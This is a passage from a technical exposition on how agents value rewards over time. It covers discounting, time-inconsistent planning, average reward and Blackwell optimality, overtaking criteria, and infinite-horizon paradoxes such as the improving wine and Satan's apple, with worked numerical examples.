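The agent can come arbitrarily close to losing the full amount by procrastinating. Suppose it can begin a chore now or put it off, losing δ for each step it waits, and nothing else about the chore affects its reward. Suppose also that the estimate is too high by ε for a chore that has been under way for h − 1 steps and too low by ε for one that has been under way for h steps. The agent then overestimates the value of waiting one step, relative to beginning now, by 2γʰε, so it waits if δ is smaller than that. It faces the same comparison at every later step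 and never begins. With γ = 0.9, h = 10 and ε = 1, it can lose almost 0.7 at every step, for a discounted total of nearly 7.

(*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* also gives a smaller bound, with 1 − γʰ in place of 1 − γ. In this example it would be about 1.1. It fits an agent that carries out all h steps before planning again, but not one that plans again at every step.)

The guarantee is better if v₀ is the exact value of some policy the agent could follow. The replanning agent then does at least as well as that policy from every state. Both Efroni and colleagues and *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024) use this result. For example, if v₀ is the exact value of a mediocre but safe routine, the agent can't end up doing worse than that routine by procrastinating.

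In practice, programs learn their estimates from the results of their own searches, and this can make the estimates worse. Suppose a learner follows its h-step plan for m steps, then updates v₀ from the rewards it received plus the old estimate of the state it reached. Efroni and colleagues prove that this can multiply the largest error by as much as γᵐ + γʰ. With γ = 0.99, m = 1 and h = 10, that is about 1.89, so the error can nearly double. They fix this by updating from the values the search has already computed for the next states. Under a mild starting condition, this multiplies the error by at most γʰ, here about 0.90.

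### Agents that foresee their own changes of plan

The agents discussed so far have been naive, meaning they plan as if they would carry out the whole plan. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call time inconsistency an artifact of bad planning because the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions. A sophisticated agent predicts its own actions correctly.

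Strotz writes that such an agent can commit itself in advance, by removing later options or attaching a penalty to them. His examples include savings clubs with poor returns and his own choice to have his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner. If commitment isn't possible, the agent can choose the best plan among those it will actually follow, which Strotz calls consistent planning.

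For example, a person with $1,100 to spend over three years might discount hyperbolically with κ = 1, which gives the years weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. If satisfaction is the logarithm of spending, the best plan divides the money in proportion to the weights: $600, $300 and $200. A year later $500 is left, but the weights for the remaining years are now 1 and 1/2, so the person spends $333 and leaves $167 for the last year. At the start, they would have paid up to about $5 for an account that enforced the original plan.

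Without such an account, foresight makes no difference here. A sophisticated person knows they will later spend two thirds of whatever is left, but with logarithmic satisfaction this doesn't change how much it is best to save, so they also spend $600 in the first year. The economist Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that naive and sophisticated savers always behave identically when satisfaction is logarithmic, though they can differ under other measures of satisfaction.

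Strotz thought people would commit themselves more often if they were certain about the future. Since their tastes and opportunities may change, they also value keeping their options open.

Lattimore and Hutter treat consistent planning as a game in which each step has its own player, who chooses only that step's action. In one of their examples, the agent at step 1 gives weights of 2, 1 and 2 to rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3. At step 2 it will give weights of 3 and 1 to rewards at steps 2 and 3. At step 1 it can take a reward of 4, worth 8 under its step 1 weights. Or it can take a reward of 1 and continue, then choose between a reward of 3 at step 2 and rewards of 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3.

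At step 1, a naive agent values continuing and then choosing the pair at 2 + 1 + 6 = 9, so it continues. But at step 2 the single reward is worth 9 and the pair only 6, so the agent takes the single reward. By the weights it had at step 1, its total is then 2 + 3 = 5. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the 8 instead of continuing.

Foresight also helps the agent that always postponed its reward. If it knows that it will take the reward at step 2, waiting at step 1 is sensible, and it receives 2/3. At step 2, it takes the reward if it expects to wait at step 3, because step 4 lies outside its two-step window. Taking the reward at every even step and waiting at every odd one is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that the agent has no reason to deviate at any single step.

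The reverse pattern is also an equilibrium, and under it the agent takes 1/2 at step 1. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one equilibrium exists under broad conditions, but there may be several with different rewards, and the theory doesn't determine which one the agent will follow. The agent must also know exactly how its weights will change. Lattimore and Hutter see the choice among equilibria as another reason to give an agent time-consistent weights from the start.

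## Long-run average reward and its refinements

An agent that maximises its long-run average reward per step, or gain, needs no end date, window or discount factor, and its conduct can't change because an end is approaching. But no finite run of rewards or losses, however large, affects the long-run average.

### When the average is enough

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot to an office and earns 6 per delivery. A round trip takes two steps by the short route and three by the long one, so the robot averages 3 per step if it always takes the short route and 2 if it always takes the long one. Choosing the long route lowers the long-run average because the robot keeps returning to the depot, and a stationary policy makes the same choice each time.

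Suppose that the robot first has to leave a warehouse to which it will never return. Using one exit does no damage, and using the other damages goods worth 1,000. Both lead to the depot, so the average reward is 3 either way and the criterion gives the robot no reason to avoid the damage. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) describes this as ignoring a policy's transient performance.

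The average reflects an irreversible choice that permanently changes the reward per step, but it does not reflect any finite loss incurred in making the change. The robot would accept damage of 1,000,000 to raise its average from 3 to 3.001, although it would need a billion steps to recover the loss.

Delay doesn't matter either. In the stock example with a limit of 1,000 units, an agent that builds up its stock at once and then collects has an average of 1,000. So does an agent that collects a single unit at each of the first million steps and only then starts to build. (Without a limit on the stock, there is no highest average, a difficulty that belongs to the next section.)

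If a task ends and the agent receives no reward afterward, every policy has a long-run average reward of zero, so the average does not distinguish between policies.

### Bias

We can recover what the average leaves out by looking at discounted totals as γ approaches 1. Let v(γ) be the expected discounted total that a stationary policy earns from a given state. For MDPs with finitely many states and actions, David Blackwell showed in 1962 that

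v(γ) = gain/(1 − γ) + bias + e(γ)

where e(γ) shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. The first term grows without limit, so a policy with a higher gain eventually wins whatever its bias. If two policies have the same gain, the bias decides.

The bias is the lasting difference between a policy's expected total reward and the total it would have earned by receiving its gain at every step. Over a long run of n steps, the expected total is therefore about n × gain + bias. If the rewards follow a strict cycle, the total keeps fluctuating around this value. In the capped stock example, an agent that builds at once earns 1,000n − 999,000 over n steps, so its bias is −999,000. Collecting once before starting to build lowers the bias by 999.

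The agent chooses one of the following plans at the start. Each pays 1 per step from the fourth step on, so they all have the same gain. The last two columns show how much the discounted total exceeds 1/(1 − γ), first as a function of γ and then in powers of ε = 1 − γ.

| Plan | First three rewards | Excess | Excess in powers of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1, 1, 7 | 6γ² | 6 − 12ε + 6ε² |
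| C | 1, 7, 1 | 6γ | 6 − 6ε |
| D | 4, 1, 4 | 3 + 3γ² | 6 − 6ε + 3ε² |

All four plans have a gain of 1. Plan A has a bias of 0 and the other three have a bias of 6, so the bias rules out A but doesn't distinguish between the others.

Policies can have the same average reward even if the agent keeps returning to every state. Suppose there are two states. In the first, the agent can either take a reward of 1 and move to the second, or take 0.75 and move there with probability ½, otherwise staying where it is. In the second, it can only return to the first, for no reward. Both policies average ½ per step. Starting from the first state, however, the policy that takes 1 has a bias of 1/4, compared with 1/6 for the other, and is better at every discount factor below 1. When policies tie, as they do here, the average may not be the most selective criterion, although *Examining average and discounted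 reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* treats it as such whenever every policy keeps returning to every state.

### Veinott's criteria

In 1969 Arthur Veinott extended this idea to a whole series of criteria. A policy is n-discount optimal if, compared with any other policy and from any starting state, the limit of

(its discounted total − the other policy's discounted total) / (1 − γ)ⁿ

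as γ approaches 1 is never negative. The series starts at n = −1. Dividing by (1 − γ)⁻¹ is the same as multiplying by 1 − γ, which removes everything except the difference in gain. At n = 0 the criterion also compares biases. Each further step magnifies differences that become small as γ approaches 1, and a policy that passes one test has passed all the earlier ones.

In the table, plan B fails at n = 1 because its excess is about 6ε less than C's, and dividing by ε leaves −6. B earns the same extra 6 as C but one step later, which does not affect the bias. C fails at n = 2 because its excess is 3ε² less than D's. C and D earn the same total extra reward at the same average time, but D splits it between an earlier and a later date. At γ = 0.9, the excesses of B, C and D are 4.86, 5.40 and 5.43.

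In an MDP with N states, a policy that is n-discount optimal for n = N − 2 also passes every later test in the series. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* that in a deterministic MDP, the number of tests needed grows at most in proportion to the square root of N, for rewards of a fixed size.

(The overtaking criterion, which compares running totals without any discounting, refines the average in another way.)

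### Blackwell optimality

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. Such a policy passes all of Veinott's tests, so it has the best gain, the best bias among policies with that gain, and so on. Plan D is the only Blackwell-optimal plan in the table.

Every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell-optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. Grand-Clément and Petrik summarise the proof. The values of a stationary policy solve a system of linear equations whose coefficients depend on γ, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two such policies' values from a given state is also a ratio of polynomials, so it is zero either for every γ or at only finitely many points.

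There are finitely many deterministic policies and finitely many states, so there is a largest discount factor below 1 at which two different value curves meet. Above it, the ranking of any two policies in a given state stays the same, so a policy that is optimal for one discount factor in this range is optimal for every higher one below 1.

*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that the same argument divides the range from 0 to 1 into finitely many segments, each with one optimal policy. The three-action example in the first section has one segment for each action, and the third action is Blackwell optimal.

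The result can fail if there are infinitely many states. In the stock example without a limit, the discounting agent stops building at γ/(1 − γ) units. This number keeps rising as γ approaches 1, so no single policy is optimal for all discount factors close to 1.

### How close to 1 is close enough?

Someone who wants a Blackwell-optimal policy could choose a high γ and solve the discounted problem, which is well understood, but they would need to know how high γ has to be.

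Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that, at some discount factors, a Blackwell-optimal policy may tie for optimal with a policy that isn't Blackwell optimal. Suppose one plan yields rewards of 1, 0, 4 and another yields 0, 4, 0, with no rewards afterwards. The first plan's discounted return exceeds the second's by 1 − 4γ + 4γ² = (1 − 2γ)², so the first is optimal for every γ, but at γ = 0.5 the two tie and a solver may return either. They therefore define the Blackwell discount factor as the point above which every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. In this example it is 0.5.

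In the stock example with a limit of L units, the agent builds all the way to the limit if γ/(1 − γ) is greater than L − 1. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 1 − 1/L, or 0.999 for a limit of 1,000.

No general bound is possible without restricting the numbers in the problem. If an agent can pay 1 now to raise every later reward by δ, it should do so only when γ is above 1/(1 + δ), which approaches 1 as δ shrinks. Allamigeon and colleagues therefore assume that all rewards are whole numbers between −W and W, and that all transition probabilities are multiples of 1/M.

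They write the threshold as an interest rate, ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. The threshold is then a positive root of a nonzero polynomial with whole-number coefficients. By a bound due to Cauchy, such a root is at least 1/(2H), where H is the size of the largest coefficient, so it can be very close to 0 only if some coefficient is large. They therefore look for polynomials with small coefficients that still determine the threshold. Earlier work compared all pairs of policies. Allamigeon and colleagues show that they need to compare only policies that differ in a single state, which roughly halves the degree of the polynomials and makes their coefficients much smaller.

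The table gives the results in terms of the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) for an MDP with N states. B is the largest binomial coefficient of N + 1, which is 462 for ten states. The constants c and c′ are positive and don't depend on N.

| Transitions | Any horizon above this is enough | Some MDPs require at least this |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 1 + 4WBMᴺ⁻¹ | (2W − 1)Mᴺ⁻¹ |
| Deterministic, W fixed | e to the power c√N log N | e to the power c′(N log N)^(1/3), for infinitely many N |

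**Stochastic transitions.** With ten states, M = 10 and W = 1, a horizon of 1.85 trillion steps is always enough, and some MDPs need a billion. The paper compares this with an earlier bound by Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, which gives about 9 × 10²⁸ steps for the same case. The new upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate in M, and the gap between them comes mainly from the factor B.

The example behind the lower bound is a gamble with an irreversible loss. (The paper minimises costs, so the signs here are reversed.) In the starting state, the agent can do nothing or take a reward of 1. If it takes the reward, it moves to the next state with probability 1/10 and otherwise stays. From each later state, it moves to the next state with probability 1/10 and otherwise returns to the start. After nine forward moves in a row, it reaches the tenth state, where it loses 1 at every step forever.

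An agent that keeps taking the reward is certain to reach the last state eventually, so its average reward is −1, while an agent that does nothing averages 0. But each attempt has only a one-in-a-billion chance of leading straight to the last state, so a discounting agent takes the reward unless its effective horizon is longer than about a billion steps. Even with γ = 0.999999, which is very patient by most standards, it takes the reward every time.

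**Deterministic transitions.** An MDP with no chance events can't produce such tiny probabilities, and the threshold is usually much further from 1. With ten states and W = 1, a horizon of 1,849 steps is always enough. Asadi and colleagues showed in 2024 that the horizon needed can grow faster than any power of N even without chance, and the new lower bound grows faster than theirs. The two exponents in the table are still far apart, and closing the gap is still an open problem.

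For the best average alone, the horizon needed in a deterministic MDP grows only with the cube of the number of states, N. Zwick and Paterson proved a bound of 8WN³ in 1996. For 100 states and W = 1, that bound is 8 million steps, while the new formula from Allamigeon and colleagues gives about 667,000. Allamigeon and colleagues also give the first bounds for general stochastic MDPs, both for the best average and for each of Veinott's later criteria.

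These are worst cases. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* reports a threshold of only about 0.83 for a grid-navigation task. Choosing γ as close to 1 as possible is not always safe either, because the computation takes longer and the terms that separate policies with equal gain and bias become so small that rounding errors can hide them.

### Hutter's equality theorem

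The results above keep the starting date fixed and let γ approach 1. One can instead keep the discount weights fixed and move the starting date ever later. Hutter compares the average of the first m rewards in a stream with the future discounted value at step k, which is the weighted average of all rewards from step k on. He proves that if the average has a limit as m grows and the discounted value has a limit as k grows, the two limits are equal.

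The theorem requires only that the rewards are bounded and that the weights have a finite sum and never increase. The reward stream doesn't have to come from an MDP, so the result also covers environments in which the agent can do permanent damage.

The long-run average reward can converge even when the discounted future value does not. The reward stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … has an average of ½, but with a constant discount factor γ, its future value is 1/(1 + γ) just before a 1 and γ/(1 + γ) just before a 0. At γ = 0.9, the future value alternates between 0.526 and 0.474 forever.

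Longer runs make the difference larger. In the stream of one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on, the average still approaches ½. With a constant γ, the future value alternately gets closer and closer to 1 and to 0, because the agent's horizon eventually covers only part of a single run. With the quadratic weights from the section on discounting, the horizon grows with age and covers more and more runs, so the future value also approaches ½.

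The opposite happens when each run is twice as long as the one before. The average reward then keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3. But the future value settles at 1/2 under the near-harmonic weights, whose horizon grows roughly with the square of the agent's age.

Hutter finds that if the horizon grows in proportion to age or faster, the future value has a limit whenever the average does. If the horizon grows in proportion to age or more slowly, the average has a limit whenever the future value does. With quadratic weights, the horizon grows in proportion to age, so either both limits exist or neither does.

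Average and discounted agents can end up behaving differently, because the theorem compares two valuations of the same stream and the agents may choose different streams. In the three-action example, an agent with γ = 0.9 takes the second action and then receives 10 at every step. Its average and its future value both approach 10, as the theorem requires, but the third action would have given it 11.

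### Average reward or discounting for continuing tasks?

Reinforcement learning researchers disagree about which criterion to use for continuing tasks, which have no natural end. Most discount future rewards. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* argues for using average reward unless the discount factor γ is part of the task itself, for example as an interest rate or a risk of breakdown.

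The paper's main argument against an artificial γ is that it has to be tuned, and the right value depends on the task and is hard to find even when the whole MDP is known. In its grid experiment, a learner with a γ below the threshold settled on an inferior policy, and one with a γ far above it learned slowly. A learner that maximises average reward has no γ to tune. If every policy eventually settles into a single group of states, the learner also has only one average to estimate, whatever state it is in. Researchers usually judge a trained agent by its undiscounted reward over a run of fixed length, which is closer to the average than to a discounted total.

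Another argument concerns learners that can't store a separate action for every state. Such a learner may have to do worse in some states to do better in others, so comparing its policies requires deciding how much each state counts. A natural choice is to weight states by how often the policy visits them in the long run. The weighted average of the discounted values then equals gain/(1 − γ) for any discount factor γ, so ranking policies by this average gives the same order as ranking them by gain, whatever the discount factor. The paper notes that Sutton and Barto also prove this identity in their textbook on reinforcement learning.

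Despite the identity, γ can still matter if states are weighted differently. It matters, for example, to someone who cares about how the agent performs from its actual starting state and so gives that state all the weight.

The case for discounting is largely practical. Backward induction always converges with discounting, but in its basic form it may not converge for averages. Discounting also reduces the random variation in some learning methods, though it introduces a systematic error. The theory of discounting holds for every finite MDP, while methods for the average usually make assumptions about which states the agent can return to. Grand-Clément and Petrik add that some of these assumptions are computationally hard to check even with a complete description of the MDP.

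Above the Blackwell discount factor, any optimal policy for the discounted problem also has the best long-run average reward, so one can use discounted methods without assumptions about the MDP's structure. In theory this removes much of the conflict between discounted and average reward, but it works in practice only if the threshold is low enough. Methods whose running time grows with 1/(1 − γ) cannot handle a horizon of a billion steps.

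Average reward is also a problem for tasks that end, because every policy would score zero. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* proposes a reset that returns the agent to the start after each episode. In two test tasks, a learner that maximised average reward with resets reached the same performance as one that maximised total reward per episode, and did so faster.

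But the two goals can favor different policies. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 10 in a four-step episode, another earns 12 in nine steps, and each reset takes one step. The second has the higher total, but the first averages 2 per step and the second only 1.2. The difference doesn't appear in the grid task because each move before the last gives a reward of −1, so the shortest route is best by both measures.

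A tiny change in policy can also change the average abruptly. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks and nothing afterwards. A policy that never breaks it has an average of 1, but one that breaks it with probability 0.0001 at each step has an average of 0, because the machine is certain to break eventually. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total falls only from 100 to about 99.

This jump is a problem for learning methods that improve a policy by small adjustments, because they get no sign that they are approaching it. But the average is the right measure for an owner who needs the machine to run indefinitely, since the discounted total is almost as high for a policy that is bound to destroy the machine as for one that never does.

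## Overtaking, and goals with no best plan

An agent that maximises its long-run average is indifferent to any finite loss. The overtaking criterion avoids this indifference without discounting. It compares the running totals of two plans and ranks one above the other if its total stays ahead from some date on. Economists devised it to decide how much one generation should save for later ones. It leaves some pairs of plans unranked, and some goals have no best plan because for every plan there is another that overtakes it.

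### Ramsey's refusal to discount

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey worked out how much of its income a nation should save if it lasts forever. He gave every generation's enjoyment the same weight because he thought discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) traces this view to Henry Sidgwick, who held that when people live cannot affect the value of their happiness, except insofar as later happiness is less certain.

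Without discounting, the total enjoyment of an endless future is usually infinite, so comparing totals can't identify the best plan. Ramsey assumed that enjoyment has an upper limit, which he called Bliss, and looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from it. The total shortfall is finite if enjoyment approaches Bliss fast enough.

The economist John Maynard Keynes gave him a short argument for the resulting rule. Suppose a nation saves z pounds a year. If it spends one pound more, it delays its progress towards Bliss by 1/z of a year, and so suffers the present shortfall for that much longer. At the best rate of saving, the enjoyment from the extra pound equals this loss, so the amount saved each year multiplied by that enjoyment equals the shortfall.

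In Ramsey's illustration, a family with £500 a year should spend £200 and save £300. Spending £200 gives it a utility of 3, which is 5 below Bliss, and spending another pound would add about 1/60. Since 300 × 1/60 = 5, the rule holds. Ramsey admitted that this was far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. He also said the most serious factor he had left out was the possibility that wars and earthquakes could destroy the savings.

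Ramsey had earlier spoken in favour of discounting, in an after-dinner talk to a private Cambridge society. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) prefer the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that the talk was about Ramsey's own life and the paper was about public policy. On this reading, Ramsey thought that a person may discount their own future but that a government may not discount other people's.

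### From Bliss to overtaking

Sukhamoy Chakravarty pointed out in 1962 that Ramsey's method fails if enjoyment has no upper limit or approaches its limit too slowly. Von Weizsäcker (1965), in *Existence of Optimal Programs of Accumulation for an Infinite Time Horizon*, proposed a comparison that does not require such a limit. According to *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions*, on the History of Economic Thought (HET) Website, Hiroshi Atsumi also proposed it that year and David Gale refined it in 1967. All three kept Ramsey's equal weights for all dates.

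Let Sₙ(A) be the total reward from plan A after n steps. Plan A overtakes plan B if there is a date N such that

Sₙ(A) > Sₙ(B) for every n from N on

When both totals settle at finite values, overtaking ranks the plan with the larger total higher, as comparing the sums directly would. It can also rank some plans whose totals grow forever. For example, a plan that yields 2 at every step overtakes one that yields 100 at the first step and 1 at every step after that. Both totals are 198 after 99 steps, and the first plan is ahead from step 100 on.

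A policy is overtaking optimal if, from every starting state, its running total of reward eventually stays at or above that of every other policy. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2020) also allows the total to remain slightly behind, as long as the gap shrinks to zero. A weaker form of optimality requires only that no other policy overtakes the policy. If two policies' totals keep passing each other, neither policy overtakes the other, so both can be optimal in the weaker sense, but neither is in the stronger one.

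Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues call the weaker form "overtaking optimal", while economists often call it "weakly maximal". Weakly maximal plans exist in many models of economic growth. Brock, in *On Existence of Weakly Maximal Programs in Von Neumann Growth Models*, proved this for a class of models with a unique best steady state, without assuming that each extra unit of consumption adds less well-being than the last. *On Existence of Overtaking Optimal Trajectories Over an Infinite Time Horizon* proved that plans of the stronger form exist for control problems under convexity assumptions, which in effect rule out increasing returns.

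### A choice that overtaking leaves open

Overtaking can fail to rank two plans even in a very small problem. In Jonsson's variation on a 1968 example by Denardo and Miller, an agent makes one choice, at the start. The first action gives it the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. The second gives it c immediately and then the same sequence one step later, so its rewards are c, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on.

This table shows the running totals for c = 0.5.

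| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total, first action | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Total, second action | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Lead of first action | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Average lead so far | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

In general, the first action leads by 2 − c after an odd number of steps and by −c after an even number. If c is between 0 and 2, the lead switches between the actions at every step, so no policy is overtaking optimal. Every policy is optimal in the weaker sense, so that criterion doesn't help choose between them. The long-run average doesn't help either, since it is 1 for both actions whatever c is.

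Average overtaking settles the matter by averaging the lead over time. Here the average lead approaches

½(2 − c) + ½(−c) = 1 − c

so the first action is better if c is below 1, the second is better if c is above 1, and they tie at c = 1. This makes sense because the stream pays 1 per step on average, so a delay of one step costs 1. In finite MDPs, average overtaking selects the same policies as the bias test from the previous section. (Blackwell optimality also breaks the tie at c = 1, in favour of the first action.)

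The HET Website gives a more lopsided example of two streams whose running totals keep changing places. One stream is 1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0 and so on, and the other is 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, 4 and so on. The first is ahead by 1 after every odd number of steps. The second is ahead after every even number, by 1, then 2, then 3. Neither stays ahead, so overtaking doesn't rank them, although most people would surely choose the second. *Sustainable Development* (2013) calls both overtaking and Ramsey's criterion "seriously incomplete" because they fail to rank many reasonable paths.

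Giving each stream a numerical score would make all streams comparable. But if the score rises whenever one generation gains and nobody loses, and similar streams get similar scores, then it must give some generations less weight than others. The Stanford encyclopedia reports this result by Peter Diamond, who credited it to Menahem Yaari.

### Jonsson's axioms

Average overtaking might look like an arbitrary repair. Jonsson shows that it follows from five conditions on how an agent ranks streams of rewards:

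1. Raising the reward at one step, and lowering none, makes a stream better.
2. Swapping the rewards of two steps makes no difference.
3. If one stream is better than another whenever both stop at the same sufficiently late date, it is at least as good without an end.
4. Putting the same reward in front of both streams does not change their ranking.
5. Adding the same stream to both does not change their ranking.

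His first theorem concerns an MDP with finitely many states and actions and an agent choosing among stationary policies. If the agent's ranking satisfies the five axioms, any policy that is best by that ranking is also best by average overtaking. The converse is false, because the plain overtaking criterion satisfies all five axioms but has no best policy in the example above.

The proof uses the stream of leads, L, which in the example is 2 − c, −c, 2 − c, −c and so on. The difference between the two reward streams at any step is the lead at that step minus the lead one step earlier. By the fifth axiom, choosing between the two actions is therefore equivalent to choosing between L and a copy of L delayed by one step, with a 0 in front. Jonsson uses an earlier result to show that an agent whose ranking satisfies the axioms ranks L at least as high as the delayed copy only if the average of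 L is at least 0. In the example this average is 1 − c, the same quantity that average overtaking uses.

Anyone who discounts will reject the second axiom, since it gives all dates equal weight. For people who accept it, the fifth axiom seems the most open to challenge. Suppose the rewards are the well-being of successive generations, and a critic gives priority to the worst off. The first two generations get 4 and 4 in the first stream, and 3 and 9 in the second, while everyone later gets 10 in both. The critic prefers the first stream. If the first generation gets 5 more in both, the streams begin with 9 and 4, and with 8 and 9, and the critic prefers the second, a reversal that the fifth axiom forbids.

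The axiom requires little more than adding up rewards if an agent's rewards already measure everything that matters, but in a theory of justice between generations it excludes concern for how well-being is distributed. Dropping the axiom would also invalidate Jonsson's alternative derivation, which uses only the first and fifth axioms and the principle that delaying a stream by one step reduces its value by the stream's average reward.

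The theorem's restriction to stationary policies also matters, because these policies produce streams that settle into a repeating pattern, apart from differences that fade away, and average overtaking can rank any two such streams. But Jonsson cites a proof that nobody can explicitly define a ranking of all streams of 0s and 1s that satisfies the first two axioms.

### The stock example without discounting

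With some goals, the agent can compare its plans perfectly well and still have no best one. In the stock example, the agent starts with one unit and at each step either adds a unit or collects a reward equal to its stock. Suppose it adds k units and then collects forever. After n steps, where n is larger than k, its total is

(1 + k)(n − k)

After n steps, an agent that makes k + 1 additions has collected n − 2k − 2 more than an agent that makes k, so it is ahead from step 2k + 3 on. For example, six additions overtake five at step 13, and 501 overtake 500 at step 1,003. One more addition always gives a higher total in the long run. Yet an agent that adds forever never collects anything, so every plan that makes a finite number of additions and then collects forever overtakes it.

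The same is true of more complicated plans. Take any plan that collects infinitely often, and replace its first collection with an addition. The agent loses one reward but gets 1 more from every later collection, so its total eventually exceeds the original plan's and stays higher. A plan that collects only finitely often has a finite total, and any plan that adds once and then collects forever overtakes it. So for every plan there is another that overtakes it, and no plan is optimal even in the weaker sense. Average overtaking doesn't help, because the better plan's lead grows without limit.

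Each replacement is an improvement, but an agent that makes all of them adds forever. An agent following the best plan for a fixed end date adds for longer as that date moves further away, and so does one following the best discounted plan as γ approaches 1. In the limit, both agents only add. Hutter warns more generally that the limit of such optimal policies can perform very poorly.

Economists know a milder version of this mistake. In many growth models, steady consumption is highest at one level of capital, known as the golden rule. *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality* describes a theorem that an economy whose capital stays clearly above this level forever is wasteful, meaning that another path would give it at least as much consumption at every date and more at some.

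Saving for future generations can have the same structure as the stock example. In a simple economy from the Stanford encyclopedia, capital earns 5% a year and the nation saves a fixed share of its income. If well-being is the logarithm of consumption, the best share to save is 40% at a discount rate of 3% a year and 98% at 0.1%. As the discount rate approaches zero, the best share approaches 100%, but if the nation saves 100%, nobody ever consumes anything.

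Without discounting, for every savings rate below 100%, some higher rate eventually produces more total well-being. A nation that saves 95% instead of 90% starts with half the consumption, but its consumption grows by 4.75% a year instead of 4.5%. Its total well-being becomes higher after about 555 years.

A goal can also lack a best plan because spreading something more thinly always gives a better result. In an example the encyclopedia attributes to Gale, endless generations share one cake that never spoils, and each extra bite adds less well-being than the last. If a share x of the cake gives well-being √x, dividing it equally among 100 generations gives a total of 10, and among 10,000 gives 100. Equal shares for all generations would be ideal, but with infinitely many generations each share would be zero.

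### Lazy agents, wine and charity

Hutter's simplest "lazy" immortal agent can take a single reward at a step of its choice and gets nothing otherwise. The reward at step k is (k − 1)/k, so it keeps rising towards 1. An agent with a life of m steps should wait until step m. An agent that follows this rule as m grows without end waits forever and gets nothing, although it could have had 0.99 at step 100. (Unlike the agent with a moving window that postponed a similar reward, this one has no window.)

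In Hutter's holiday example, √l consecutive days of work earn l days off. As the horizon grows, the best finite plans approach working forever, which is the worst endless plan. But immortality alone does not force the agent to work forever. It could work for one day and rest for one, work for two and rest for four, work for three and rest for nine, and so on. After 100 rounds, about 98.5% of its days have been holidays, and the share approaches 100%, so no plan has a higher long-run average.

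Philosophers have discussed the same problem. In 1983 John Pollock imagined an immortal person with a bottle of wine that gets better every day. On any day, waiting one more day would be better than opening it, but never opening it is the worst choice. Cliff Landesman gave a practical example in 1995, a charitable trust. If the trust's money earns 5% a year and the need for help never falls, spending the money next year will help more people than spending it now, but a trustee who follows this reasoning every year never helps anyone.

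Chance makes the trap less obvious. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), which looks for situations where highly capable AI systems might fail, describes a coin game of this kind. The agent starts with $2 and may quit before any flip. Heads increases its winnings. Tails on flip k wipes them out and costs it another k dollars. If heads triples the winnings, one more flip always raises the expected value, and an agent that plans to quit after ten flips expects to gain about $113. But an agent that always flips once more will eventually see tails, and can only lose. The same paper describes a reservoir that an agent can tap once or maintain at a cost. An agent that effectively believes in an infinite horizon keeps paying to maintain the reservoir and never taps it.

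An agent can't avoid the trap just by correctly predicting its own conduct. If the owner of the wine knows that they will never open it, they should open it today. If they know that they will open it on some later day, they should wait. No rule for when to open the bottle meets both conditions. If the rule has them open it on a certain day, they would do better to wait for the next day on which the rule would have them open it. If there is no such day, the rule would leave the bottle unopened forever once the first day had passed, so opening it the day after would be better than following the rule.

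Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) analysed puzzles of this type in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. In their best-known case, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve one after another. She enjoys each slice, but if she eats infinitely many, God will expel her from Eden. Eating any one slice can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so she should eat it whatever she does with the others. But if she follows this reasoning for every slice, she eats them all and loses Eden.

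They argue that if Eve can bind herself, she should commit to some large finite number of slices. If she can't, she may choose rationally every time and still lose Eden. They conclude that a predictable disaster does not prove that any of the choices leading to it was irrational. Someone who objects that rationality applies to whole plans, and that Eve's plan is plainly a bad one, still has to say how many slices she should eat, and every finite number is worse than the next one up.

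### Why finite MDPs have a best policy

None of these traps can arise in an MDP with finitely many states and actions if one uses average overtaking or Blackwell optimality. Such an MDP has only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, and average overtaking ranks any two of them from a given starting state, so at least one ranks highest from that state. By Blackwell's theorem, a single policy ranks highest from every starting state, and no policy that depends on the date does better.

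The wine example needs infinitely many states, one for each level of quality. If the number of levels were finite, the wine would eventually stop improving and the owner could drink it. In the stock example, an upper limit on the stock would give the agent a reason to stop adding. Gale's cake would have a best division if it consisted of a fixed number of crumbs.

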